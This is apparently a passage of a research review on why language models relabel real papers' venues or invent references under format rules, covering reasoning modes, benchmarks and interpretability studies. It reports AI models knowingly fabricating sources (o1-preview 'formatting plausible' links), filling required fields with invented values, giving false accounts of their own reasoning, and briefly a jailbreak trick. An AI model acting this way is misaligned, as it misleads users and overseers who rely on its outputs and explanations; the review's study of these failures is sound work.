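A wrong journal can also come from another real paper. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a reference in which GPT-5 gave the details of a different 2016 article by the same first author on the same kind of cancer. The volume, issue and pages were consistent with one another because they all belonged to that article, so the model found the wrong record rather than adjusting the right one. The Autoformer reference can't be a complete substitution like this, but a check of the other distortions could look for it.

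Whether some references count as distorted may also depend on how the checkers identified the paper. Researchers sometimes publish a conference paper and later a journal version with a similar title, as Goodfellow and his colleagues did with generative adversarial networks. A reference that mixes the two might look like a relocated conference paper, even though a journal article exists.

Both models also distorted references at their lowest reasoning settings, in 4.8 and 6.8 per cent of cases. Reasoning mode is therefore not necessary for the error, unless those settings left some reasoning in place. Gemini's lowest setting was "minimal" rather than off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that visible reasoning persisted across six models even with thinking mode switched off, and that it was more common with open-ended questions than with yes-or-no ones. Niimi's ban on explanations probably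 suppressed most visible reasoning. If some reasoning remained, he compared less reasoning with more, and removing it altogether could have a larger effect.

The totals don't show whether a model gave the right journal for a paper without reasoning and a false one for the same paper with reasoning. Niimi let the models choose the papers, so the lists from different settings need not overlap. One way to check for such changes would be to give a model a fixed set of titles and ask for their venues with reasoning off and on. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares a model's answers to each question in the same way, and finds cases where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

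He says he did not examine the reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. If a trace mentioned NeurIPS before the model answered with an IEEE journal, that would be strong evidence that the model had recalled the true venue. A trace that did not mention NeurIPS would be harder to interpret, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

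Some companies provide summaries of the reasoning instead of the full trace, and these may be even less useful. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, scored such summaries for signs that the model was checking authors, titles and other details. Higher reasoning effort produced more of these signs, but at a given effort level, reference lists whose summaries described more checking were not consistently more accurate.

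### How far the result generalises

Niimi found the same broad pattern in models from OpenAI and Google. He argues that this rules out explanations specific to one implementation, and he takes it as evidence of "a fundamental limitation of reasoning". The agreement does make such explanations less likely, but the two companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so a shared training practice could produce the pattern without any limit inherent to reasoning.

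GPT-5.2 gave more fully correct references with reasoning than without it, while Gemini gave fewer. It's unclear how much of this difference comes from the models and how much from the settings, since Niimi tested one at "medium" effort and the other at "high".

Two models is a small sample for a task on which models vary so much. In Naser's audit of ten models, the share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better, as the older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate of 48.8 per cent. Results can also change when someone repeats the same request. *GhostCite* (2026) measured the stability of references across repeated runs and reported averages of at most 0.58 for real references and at most 0.23 for hallucinated ones. A second run of the journal-only prompts would probably produce a rather different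 set of false references, even if the overall rates stayed similar.

Niimi overstates the problem in describing the rule as one that the models' knowledge could not satisfy. Computer science has plenty of journals, and at least 133 of the 250 references GPT-5.2 gave with reasoning were fully correct journal articles. On some topics, though, the models may have run out of articles they could recall before reaching ten. Counting the genuine articles on each topic would show whether distortions were more common where there were few.

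The ban on refusals further limits the conclusion, because GPT-5.2 can object to some impossible requests when the format allows it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested the model on writing text without a particular letter. It failed 493 times, but in 443 of these cases it had recognised that the instruction was infeasible and explained why. (The explanation contained the forbidden letter, so it counted as a failure.) This does not show that GPT-5.2 would have objected to the journal-only request, since a missing letter is much easier to reason about than a half-remembered venue. Other models objected much less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, did so in only one of its 288 failures.

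Niimi acknowledges several of these limits, including the single domain, the small number of models and the deliberately strict rule. He also recommends letting models say "I don't know" or use a predefined fallback. That recommendation makes sense only if changing the request could help, which fits poorly with the idea of a fundamental limitation.

### Later tests of constraints and reasoning

No one seems to have published a replication of the journal-only experiment. Later work has tested constraints and reasoning separately, without measuring distortion as Niimi did.

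The closest study of constraints complicates his account of models without reasoning. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models for references on 144 questions from six domains, including medicine and the humanities. One version of the prompt required references published within a given range of years. No more than 2.6 per cent of the references were outside that range, but the share that the researchers could match to a real paper fell from 38.1 to 11.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet, and from 23.5 to 1.9 per cent for GPT-4o.

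GPT-4o and the two small open models in the study have no reasoning mode, yet they met the constraint and gave fewer real references as a result. Niimi's models at their lowest reasoning settings mostly kept real references and broke the journal-only rule. Models can therefore comply without reasoning, and the type of constraint probably matters. A model can satisfy a date rule by writing a permitted number, but replacing the name of the famous conference where a paper appeared may be much harder.

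The drop in real references was larger than chance would plausibly explain. For Claude Sonnet it was 26.1 percentage points (95 per cent interval 20.7 to 31.7, allowing for similarity among references on the same question). But all the date ranges ended in 2025, and half of them covered five years or less. Models' knowledge of recent papers is weaker, so the constraint both restricted the form of the answer and moved the request into an area of weaker knowledge. Testing a range of older years would separate these effects. Extra demands did not always reduce the share of real papers. When the prompt asked for a survey of related work with eight references, Claude Sonnet's share rose to 47.5 per cent.

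Zhao and colleagues have no category for distortion, and their matching procedure would miss most of it. They give each reference a similarity score in which the title counts for 60 per cent, the authors for 20, the year for 15 and the venue for 5. They treat a reference as real if it scores 0.85 or more. The relocated Autoformer reference has the right title, authors and year, so it would score at least 0.95 and count as real. So would most of the conference papers that Niimi's models moved to journals.

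Mobini and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning when no output format was imposed. They gave GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5.2, the titles and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. The model had no search tool. With high effort, the share of references they could verify rose from 78.3 to 84.8 per cent, with increases in every research field they reported. The share with correct details rose from 61.5 to 71.7 per cent.

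This makes it unlikely that reasoning harms references in general, at least in recent OpenAI models, and it agrees with the improvement in GPT-5.2's authenticity scores. It doesn't test Niimi's more specific claim about what happens when the truth conflicts with a rule. Their definition of correct details covers titles, authors, years and identifiers but not venues, so the Autoformer reference with the changed venue would count as correct here too. Even the low-effort setting involved some reasoning.

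Tests that don't involve references have had mixed results. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond when they lack the relevant knowledge, reasoning models hallucinated more often than non-reasoning models. But the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. Differences between reasoning and non-reasoning models may therefore come partly from how companies train them. Niimi's design has an advantage here because he changed the setting within each model.

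Impossible coding tasks are a closer parallel to a request that a model cannot truthfully satisfy. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 open models 270 impossible coding requests and 91 similar but solvable ones. The largest models still invented nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages on 85 per cent of the relevant prompts. Models tended to refuse requests that looked suspicious and comply with those that looked ordinary, even though both were impossible. The study also found a type of failure in reasoning models that was absent from earlier models. These results show false compliance beyond references, but inventing a package is fabrication rather than the alteration of a known fact. The evidence that reasoning increases the alteration of real facts still comes from Niimi's 59 relabelled papers, compared with 29 at the lowest settings.

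## Why a model changes a known fact instead of inventing or declining

Counts of relabelled papers don't show what happens between the request and the false venue. One plausible account runs in stages. The topic makes a strongly remembered paper the likeliest answer, the journals-only rule counts against it, and the model then finds another paper, changes the field that breaks the rule, invents a paper or declines. Niimi suggests something close to this, though he says that his study did not examine the mechanism. Most of the evidence for the separate stages comes from other tasks, and some stages have much better support than others:

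| Stage | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A famous paper is the likeliest answer | Models reproduce heavily cited papers more accurately than obscure ones | Shown for references |
| The rule counts against that paper | Models name far fewer conferences when they reason | Shown as an effect; how it happens is conjecture |
| The model finds a genuine journal article | Such articles become more common with reasoning | Probable, though the figures are net changes |
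| The model changes the venue | Records such as the relocated Autoformer paper | Conjecture, since no test shows that the model knew the true venue |
| The model invents a paper | Nonexistent articles in real journals | Shown as an outcome; that it happens for want of a suitable paper is conjecture |
| The model declines | None, because the format ruled out refusals | Untested for this request |

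### Why changing one field may be the easiest repair

The schema in the journal-only experiment lists the author first, then the year, title, journal, volume, issue number and pages. A model that fills it in order has already written Autoformer's authors, year and title when it reaches the journal field. It can't delete them, so it can no longer switch to another paper. Its memory that Autoformer appeared at NeurIPS makes "NeurIPS" more likely, while the field name and the journals-only rule make journal names more likely. If the memory is stronger, the model writes "NeurIPS" and violates the constraint. Otherwise, it writes a journal name, which is a distortion.

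Reasoning mode should reduce distortion, because the model can consider a paper's venue and drop the paper before it writes the record. The extra journal articles are consistent with this. The remaining distortions may have occurred because the model chose papers by topic while reasoning and left their venues until later, or because it had the venues wrong from the start. An easy test would be to put the journal field first. If models distort because they commit to a paper too early, this should reduce distortion. It might also increase fabrication, because the model would then need a paper to match the journal it had named.

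A false record can be more likely than a true one even when the model usually gets the venue right. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what comes before. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of starting a record with Autoformer and then a 30 per cent chance of naming a journal instead of NeurIPS. The false record has a probability of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. A real but little-known journal article might have a 2 per cent chance of coming up and then a 90 per cent chance of getting its correct venue, so its true record has a probability of 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. The false record is more than three times as likely, although the model would give Autoformer's real venue 70 per cent of the time.

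When a topic has no famous paper, the model has no well-remembered authors and title to keep, so it generates every field from general patterns, as in the invented surveys in broad journals. An invented paper can be a journal article as easily as a conference paper, so following the rule doesn't require changing a known fact. Niimi similarly attributes distortion to cases where the model has learned about a paper that breaks the rule, and fabrication to cases where it has learned nothing relevant. He infers this from overall totals and a few examples, and does not report whether the invented papers were concentrated in topics with few famous ones.

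He offers two hypotheses about the cause. One compares the error to the availability heuristic, the human tendency to rely on examples that come to mind easily. On this view, the model alters a well-known conference paper instead of searching thoroughly for a real journal article. His data might allow a partial check, because the students recorded citation counts with the true references. If the relabelled papers had more citations than the genuine journal articles, that would weakly support the hypothesis. The support would be weak because the most famous computer-science papers tend to be conference papers.

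The other hypothesis is "constraint-based sycophancy". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that match what the user seems to want at the expense of the truth. Researchers have mostly studied it in discussions and debates, where a model adopts the user's opinion, and Niimi extends the idea to format requirements. This could explain why a model gives a false answer that meets the requirement instead of breaking the requirement. It doesn't explain why the model changes the details of a real paper when an invented one would satisfy the user equally well. Availability does explain that, so both hypotheses may be partly right.

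Some evidence suggests that the wording of a request affects how often models hallucinate. In *Refusing the Impossible*, presenting an impossible coding task as routine work raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points compared with asking about it as a question. This looks like pressure to comply, but it could also arise because working code usually follows a request for working code in the text that models learn from.

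### How a constraint changes what a model recalls

An older benchmark shows more closely how a rule about form can lead a model away from true answers. *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both long superseded, to list books by a given author that met a further condition, without access to search. The titles the models listed fell into three groups: books by the author that met the condition, books by the author that didn't, and titles that were not by the author.

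Two of the conditions make an instructive comparison. For both of them, only about one in ten of an author's books qualified on average, but GPT-4 went wrong in different ways:

| Condition | By the author, meets it | By the author, breaks it | Not by the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title starts with a given letter | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Title ends with a given letter | 23% | 54% | 23% |

A model can satisfy a first-letter rule by writing the letter and continuing with any plausible title. Abdin and colleagues point out that a last-letter rule requires it to look ahead to the end of the title. Most of GPT-4's errors were titles the author had not written when the rule was easy to follow, and real books by the author that broke the rule when it was hard. GPT-3.5's errors shifted in the same direction.

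Whether a model breaks a rule or gives a false answer may depend on how easily it can write something that satisfies the rule. This would fit the finding that Zhao and colleagues' models obeyed date ranges, while Niimi's models mostly broke a journals-only rule at their lowest reasoning settings. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Abdin and colleagues also asked the models to list all of an author's books first and then pick out the ones that qualified. With this method, the share of titles not by the author rose from 26 to 33 per cent for GPT-4 and from 20 to 44 per cent for GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that the models sometimes listed false titles in the first step to satisfy the condition in the second.

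Their best example is a request for books with titles beginning with "v" by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, who wrote mainly about Latin American politics. GPT-4's supposedly complete list began with "Vatican and the Kremlin" and "Vatican in World Politics", followed by four titles about the Catholic Church and authoritarian regimes in Austria, Italy, Portugal and Spain, none of which begins with "v". Fitzgibbon wrote none of the six. The required letter apparently led the model to the Vatican, and the Vatican titles then made other books about the Church more likely, even though they didn't meet the condition. The request did have a correct answer, *Visual Outline of Latin American History* (1938), which the model failed to recall.

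This example is probably not typical. For first-letter conditions like this one, listing all the books first lowered GPT-4's share of wrongly attributed titles from 41 to 36 per cent. The largest rise, from 12 to 46 per cent, came when the title had to contain the name of a city. Much of the overall rise may have nothing to do with the condition, because a long list requires the model to recall more titles than a short one, and its recall is weak. In the first step, 42 per cent of the titles GPT-4 listed were not by the author, and this share fell to 33 per cent among the titles picked out as meeting the condition.

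The 33 per cent also doesn't measure invention alone, because Abdin and colleagues counted real books by other people together with books that don't exist. Checking each title against every book ever written would have been impractical. The two Vatican titles match real books from around 1950, by Camille Cianfarra and Avro Manhattan. If GPT-4 was recalling those books, it attached real titles to the wrong author, which is closer to moving Autoformer to another journal than to inventing a paper. But the titles are generic enough that the match could be a coincidence.

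When the prompt included a complete list of the author's books, wrongly attributed titles almost disappeared, but about a fifth of GPT-4's choices still broke the condition. Recalling the right items and applying the condition to them are therefore separate problems.

### Planning towards a required ending

In the Fitzgibbon example, the requirement applied to the beginning of the title. A journal name comes after the authors and title, so a requirement to include one can affect which paper the model chooses only if the model takes it into account before reaching that field. Models can plan ahead in this way, at least in poetry.

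In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They looked for features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features strengthened or weakened others. They then changed the features to see whether the output changed as expected.

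Researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model reworded the line to lead up to "habit", so the planned ending had shaped the words before it. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" as the model completed 25 other poems, it ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

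This shows that a model can work towards a requirement it will meet only later, but not that it will overwrite a fact to do so, because a poem about a rabbit has no true version to distort. The evidence is also patchy. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

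In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it worked out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. When the user suggested an answer, the model chose intermediate steps that led to it. This is closer to what might happen when a model reasons about a reference, starting from the required result and then adding supporting details. But the model didn't know the correct value, so it invented steps to reach the suggested answer rather than altering a known fact.

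The most relevant finding for references, by Lindsey and colleagues, is that the model worked out the year 1995 in a citation to the journal *Polymer* partly by adding the volume number, 36, to a number linked to the journal's founding. The feature involved normally helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced it with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

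So a model can calculate one field of a reference from others without remembering it. Here the result was correct, but the same calculation would give a plausible year for a paper that had never appeared in *Polymer*. A model that has named a false journal may be able to make the remaining fields match it in a similar way. In the journal-only schema, the year comes before the volume, so the model would have to calculate the volume from the year, and no one has shown that it does.

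### Why declining loses

A model could avoid all these errors by declining to answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes this less likely when the subject is famous. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, but features for familiar people and topics suppress it. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

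The mechanism can fail when the model recognises the name but hasn't learned the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study, it declined. When the team suppressed the model's features for familiar names and known answers, it eventually declined the Karpathy question too.

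If this carries over to other models, a paper's fame makes false answers more likely both by making the paper easy to recall and by switching off the model's tendency to decline. The team had to change the features by unusually large amounts to get these effects, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

The format may also remove the points where a model could stop and admit that it does not know. In a separate test, a trick prompt got the same model to begin answering a harmful request. The model broke off only when it started a new sentence, and telling it not to use punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective. A list of records with no explanations has no sentence breaks. The comparison is only an analogy, because refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from admitting ignorance.

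Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look for the cause in how developers test models. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the other might give partial credit. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average and declining scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Developers who choose and train models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

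Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but the formula gives 3.) The model with a 30 per cent chance now expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing, and does better to decline.

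This explains guessing better than it explains altering a known fact. A model that can recall NeurIPS has almost no chance of being right with an IEEE journal, so a grader that checked the venue would give the altered record zero, the same as declining. Distortion scores better only when the grader checks the form and not the facts:

| Response to a request for a journal article | Grader checks form only | Grader checks facts only | Grader checks both |
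|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine journal article | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conference paper, correctly described | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conference paper moved to a journal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented journal article | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some graders check only form. IFEval, one of the ten benchmarks, uses a program to test whether a response follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and gives no credit for declining. Graders that check facts sometimes make mistakes. If one misses a false venue 5 per cent of the time, a response that moves the paper to a journal scores 0.05 points on average, while declining scores zero. The matching procedure that Zhao and colleagues used would miss the false venue almost every time.

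It remains unclear whether developers trained these models on rewards of this kind. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, list reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as a typical way to train reasoning models. In such training, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well. If some of the rewards were for following instructions about form, with no check on the facts, they would favour distortion over declining. But this is an inference from how people test and train models in general, and it doesn't establish what OpenAI or Google rewarded in GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

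*Refusing the Impossible* tested 17 models and found that 31 per cent of their responses to impossible requests were refusals and 54 per cent were hallucinations. As far as the controls can show, the models were not answering impossible requests to avoid refusing too much, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable tasks. They were much better at recognising some problems than others, catching 86 per cent of misspelled package names but inventing code for 94 per cent of correctly spelled fictional ones. A half-remembered venue is probably more like the fictional package, because nothing about it looks wrong.

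A model may invent an answer even when the prompt allows it to decline. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only "if you know". In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Evidence that a model knows its answer is false

A model might give a false answer because it has failed to notice the problem, or it might have the relevant information and comply anyway. OpenAI (2024) found some evidence of the second in its safety report on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It used GPT-4o to check the model's reasoning and final answers for deception across 102,443 artificial prompts. In 389 cases (0.38 per cent), GPT-4o found a false answer and some sign in the reasoning that o1-preview had recognised it as false. These "intentional hallucinations" mostly occurred when the prompt asked for articles, websites, books or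 similar sources that o1-preview couldn't look up.

In one conversation about brownie recipes, the user asked for more references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should therefore "format plausible ones". It then listed a dozen references with made-up links and summaries, without mentioning this limitation.

The rate is a share of all responses, many of which presumably had nothing to do with references. It must have been higher, perhaps much higher, among requests for sources, but OpenAI did not report that figure. The monitor also made mistakes. It was 92 per cent accurate on a small internal test, and 221 of its 811 flags in the main study had fairly harmless causes, such as an answer that was cut short. The finding is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about how often current models do this.

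OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request, which fits the sycophancy hypothesis reasonably well. But the model fabricated the brownie links, and its reasoning referred to a limit on its abilities. The reasoning would show a distortion only if it contained the true detail that the answer then changed.

Coding answers can also show that a model has noticed a problem. In *Refusing the Impossible*, some models warned that a package might not exist or a task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Stronger models did this more often. Recognising a problem therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stop. But two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning, and it's impossible to tell from the responses alone how many of those models had noticed anything wrong. In other cases a model solved a different task or dropped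 a requirement without saying so, which is another kind of false compliance.

A model's stated reasoning is limited evidence of why it changed a fact. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents that contradicted facts about various people and works, then compared the explanations a model gave when it accepted a document under one prompt and rejected it under another. Explanations for opposite answers were nearly as similar (0.784, where 1 means practically identical) as explanations for the same answer (0.817). Explanations for unrelated questions scored 0.140.

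One document falsely described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, as a politician. Under both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki was an astronomer who had helped discover a famous comet and also taught guitar. It rejected the document under one prompt, but under the other it accepted the document and gave the false occupation, suggesting that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician.

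This resembles distortion more closely than the brownie links do, because the correct fact appears just before the wrong answer. The pressure came from a contradictory source, though, not from a rule about form. The result also suggests that a reasoning trace might not show why the model gave Autoformer another venue, even if the trace included NeurIPS. The comparison uses only 71 pairs of opposite answers, and in one model, GPT-4o, the explanations did change clearly with the answer.

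### When reasoning helps compliance and when it hurts

In the journal-only experiment, reasoning made models follow a rule more often, but several other studies have found the reverse. Fu and colleagues gave 23 reasoning models maths problems with added instructions, such as answering in Chinese, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best model followed all the instructions in only 50.7 per cent of its answers. Training for better reasoning tended to make models follow instructions less well, and compliance fell as the reasoning grew longer. They suggest this is because a long chain of reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the final answer.

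These results needn't conflict with Niimi's, because a model can rule out conference papers before it starts writing an answer, whereas it has to avoid commas at every step until the end.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) gives the best evidence that the type of rule matters. The paper compares five sizes of the open model Qwen3 on IFEval, each with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the overall pass rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10 and 20 per cent of prompts switched between pass and fail. It raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for rules about the overall structure of an answer and lowered it by 8.5 points for rules about exact local form, which a single stray word or punctuation mark can break.

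He formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason for doubt. But he applied the same groups to four models from another family, Hunyuan, and found the same pattern in all four. Structural rules improved by 11 to 20 points, and local rules worsened by 5 to 10. Part of the decline on local rules came from differences in answer length. When he compared only answers of similar length, the Qwen3 decline shrank to about 2 points.

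A journals-only rule fits neither group exactly, because it restricts which paper the model can name, not how the model arranges the text. It seems closer to the structural rules because the model benefits from comparing candidates before it answers, which would explain why reasoning helped so much. The schema also made the local form easy, so reasoning had little opportunity to make it worse.

However, IFEval measures compliance and can't detect false facts, and its instructions rarely force a model to choose between obeying and telling the truth. So Senthil Kumar's results help explain why violations fell in the journal-only experiment, but not why distortions rose.

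How often reasoning models decline also seems to vary by task. In tests reported by OpenAI, o1-preview gave wrong answers to 44 per cent of short factual questions, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-4o, which had no reasoning mode. But on a set of ambiguous questions where the right answer was "Unknown", o1-preview chose it only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-4o. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so these figures can't isolate its effect, but they suggest that a model with better factual accuracy isn't always more likely to decline.

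A constraint can also make an answer worse even when the correct answer already satisfies it. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took tasks that a model had solved and extracted rules from its successful answer, such as its length or method. They then added five of these rules to the request and ran the task again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 85.0 per cent of the questions that required combining several facts. Most of the other models did worse.

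Some of that loss would have happened with any change to the wording. Six smaller models lost 2 to 7 per cent of their correct answers when the request was made longer without added rules, and 9 to 14 per cent when rules were added. When an answer failed, more of the model's attention was also on the rules. This fits the idea that constraints distract from the task, though the attention could be a symptom of the failure instead of its cause.

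The journals-only rule might therefore cause a wrong venue by disrupting the model's recall, rather than by leading it to change the correct venue to fit. Autoformer was published at a conference, so a comparison with a conference-only rule would help separate the two explanations. If the model gave more wrong venues under both rules than under no rule, disrupted recall would be a likely cause. If errors rose only under the journals-only rule, and the false venues were nearly all journals, it would be much more likely that the model was changing the venue to comply.

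## What required fields, enforced formats and rewriting do to content

A rule about venues is one of several ways a format can conflict with the truth. A model can fabricate an entry for a required field when there is no evidence for one, and it can distort a known fact when the form excludes the correct answer. It can also change the claims of a text it is rewriting, even though the correct wording is in its input.

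### Required fields with no evidence behind them

Usman built *PhantomFill* around questions that nobody could answer from the input. He wrote 40 social-media posts and gave each one counts of likes and replies, but no text from any reply. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. For each post, he asked models how people had reacted, using three answer formats:

- free text of two to four sentences;
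- a schema with escape values, which were "insufficient_evidence" for fixed-choice fields and null for text and lists;
- a schema with required fields and no escape values, which called for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

He reports two metrics. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs that give concrete values for unanswerable fields when the schema has no escape values. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100 per cent minus the fabrication rate measured with a schema that has escape values. A program can calculate both, because any concrete claim about the replies must be invented. Free-text outputs needed another language model to judge them.

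These are the fabrication rates for the posts, as percentages of 40 trials (53 for Opus with either schema):

| Model | Free text | Schema with escape values | Required fields, no escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
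| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5, whose rate rose from 2 per cent or less to 100 per cent when the schema had no escape values, a difference that chance can't explain.

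Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5 much better than most of the other models. Eight of the nine open models fabricated in at least 82 per cent of their free-text answers, so required fields could hardly raise their rates. Sonnet's rate was slightly lower with required fields than in free text, and Haiku's fell from 55 per cent to zero.

Haiku's fabrication rate was zero because it refused the schema in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet, the middle-sized model of the three, usually filled in the form and so fabricated most. Usman takes this as evidence that resistance comes from training, not size. That is plausible, but three models from one company can't show what in their training made the difference. Oddly, Haiku fabricated more often when the schema gave it an honest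 option, perhaps because a schema without one made the problem easier to notice.

A second set of inputs consisted of 20 customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of its free-text answers, none with escape values and all 20 with required fields, but the fields differed:

| Required field | Type | Outputs with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
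| Customer's sentiment | Fixed choice | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. It could do this because a required text field still has room for a disclaimer, which a fixed list of sentiments lacks. The 100 per cent figure counts outputs with at least one invented value, and in 17 of the 20 outputs the sentiment was the only invented value. Some of these values were closer to guesses than to pure inventions. When a ticket showed high priority and three earlier contacts, GPT-5.5 called the customer "frustrated", a reasonable guess that appeared in the form as a finding.

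None of the Claude models fabricated on the tickets in any format. Even Sonnet, which had described imaginary crowds in 90 per cent of its forms, refused all 20 tickets with required fields. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat inventing an individual's words as worse than describing a crowd. He also notes that a request for a verbatim quote makes the missing evidence more obvious. When the ticket included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't due to general caution.

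Refusing causes a practical problem, which Usman calls the refusal tax. Software that expects a filled-in form can't read a paragraph of prose, so Haiku's 40 honest refusals would look like crashes. In the test with posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both fabrication and broken formats. On the tickets, Opus returned valid structured data of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This broke the required schema, but a program could still read the explanation.

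In a small test with ten trials per model, an instruction not to infer sentiment had no effect on fabrication in required fields for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. But Phi-4 went from fabricating every time to never fabricating, so results from one model don't reliably predict those from another.

The inputs were synthetic, in English and from only two domains. Usman accessed the commercial models through their companies' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. The judge of the free-text answers agreed with a second judge 93 per cent of the time, but agreement was moderate (0.61) after correcting for chance. Most importantly for the question of altered facts, *PhantomFill* measures fabrication, not distortion.

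### Do models use escape values?

GPT-5.5 used the escape values in every trial on the posts, Opus in 91 per cent, Haiku in 42, Gemma 4 26B in 40, Sonnet in 10 and the remaining open models in 8 or less.

Usman then tested five open models with constrained decoding, which prevented them from refusing in prose. Without escape values, the models fabricated answers in 98 to 100 per cent of trials. They still fabricated answers in every trial when the format allowed escape values such as "insufficient_evidence". They never used an escape value for the sentiment, themes or reaction, and used one 12 times for the level of controversy, in forms that contained invented answers elsewhere.

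He takes this to mean that models do not use the option when it would mean giving no answer. The evidence is thin, because all 12 cases came from two small models and the other three never used an escape value. The five models also fabricated in 82 to 100 per cent of their free-text answers, so the test gives little evidence of how enforcement affects a model that would otherwise be honest. Haiku would be more informative to test, because constrained decoding would block the prose refusals it relied on.

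Small models can use an escape value such as "none" in some settings. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the answer options for each group of five reading-comprehension questions about the same passage into one list, then removed the correct answers to two of the questions. The instructions allowed models to answer "none", but Qwen2.5-7B gave a false answer to 94.5 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was missing. The rate fell to 38.0 per cent when the researchers asked the questions separately and included "none of these" among the options. In *PhantomFill*, the same model invented an answer in every trial that offered escape values.

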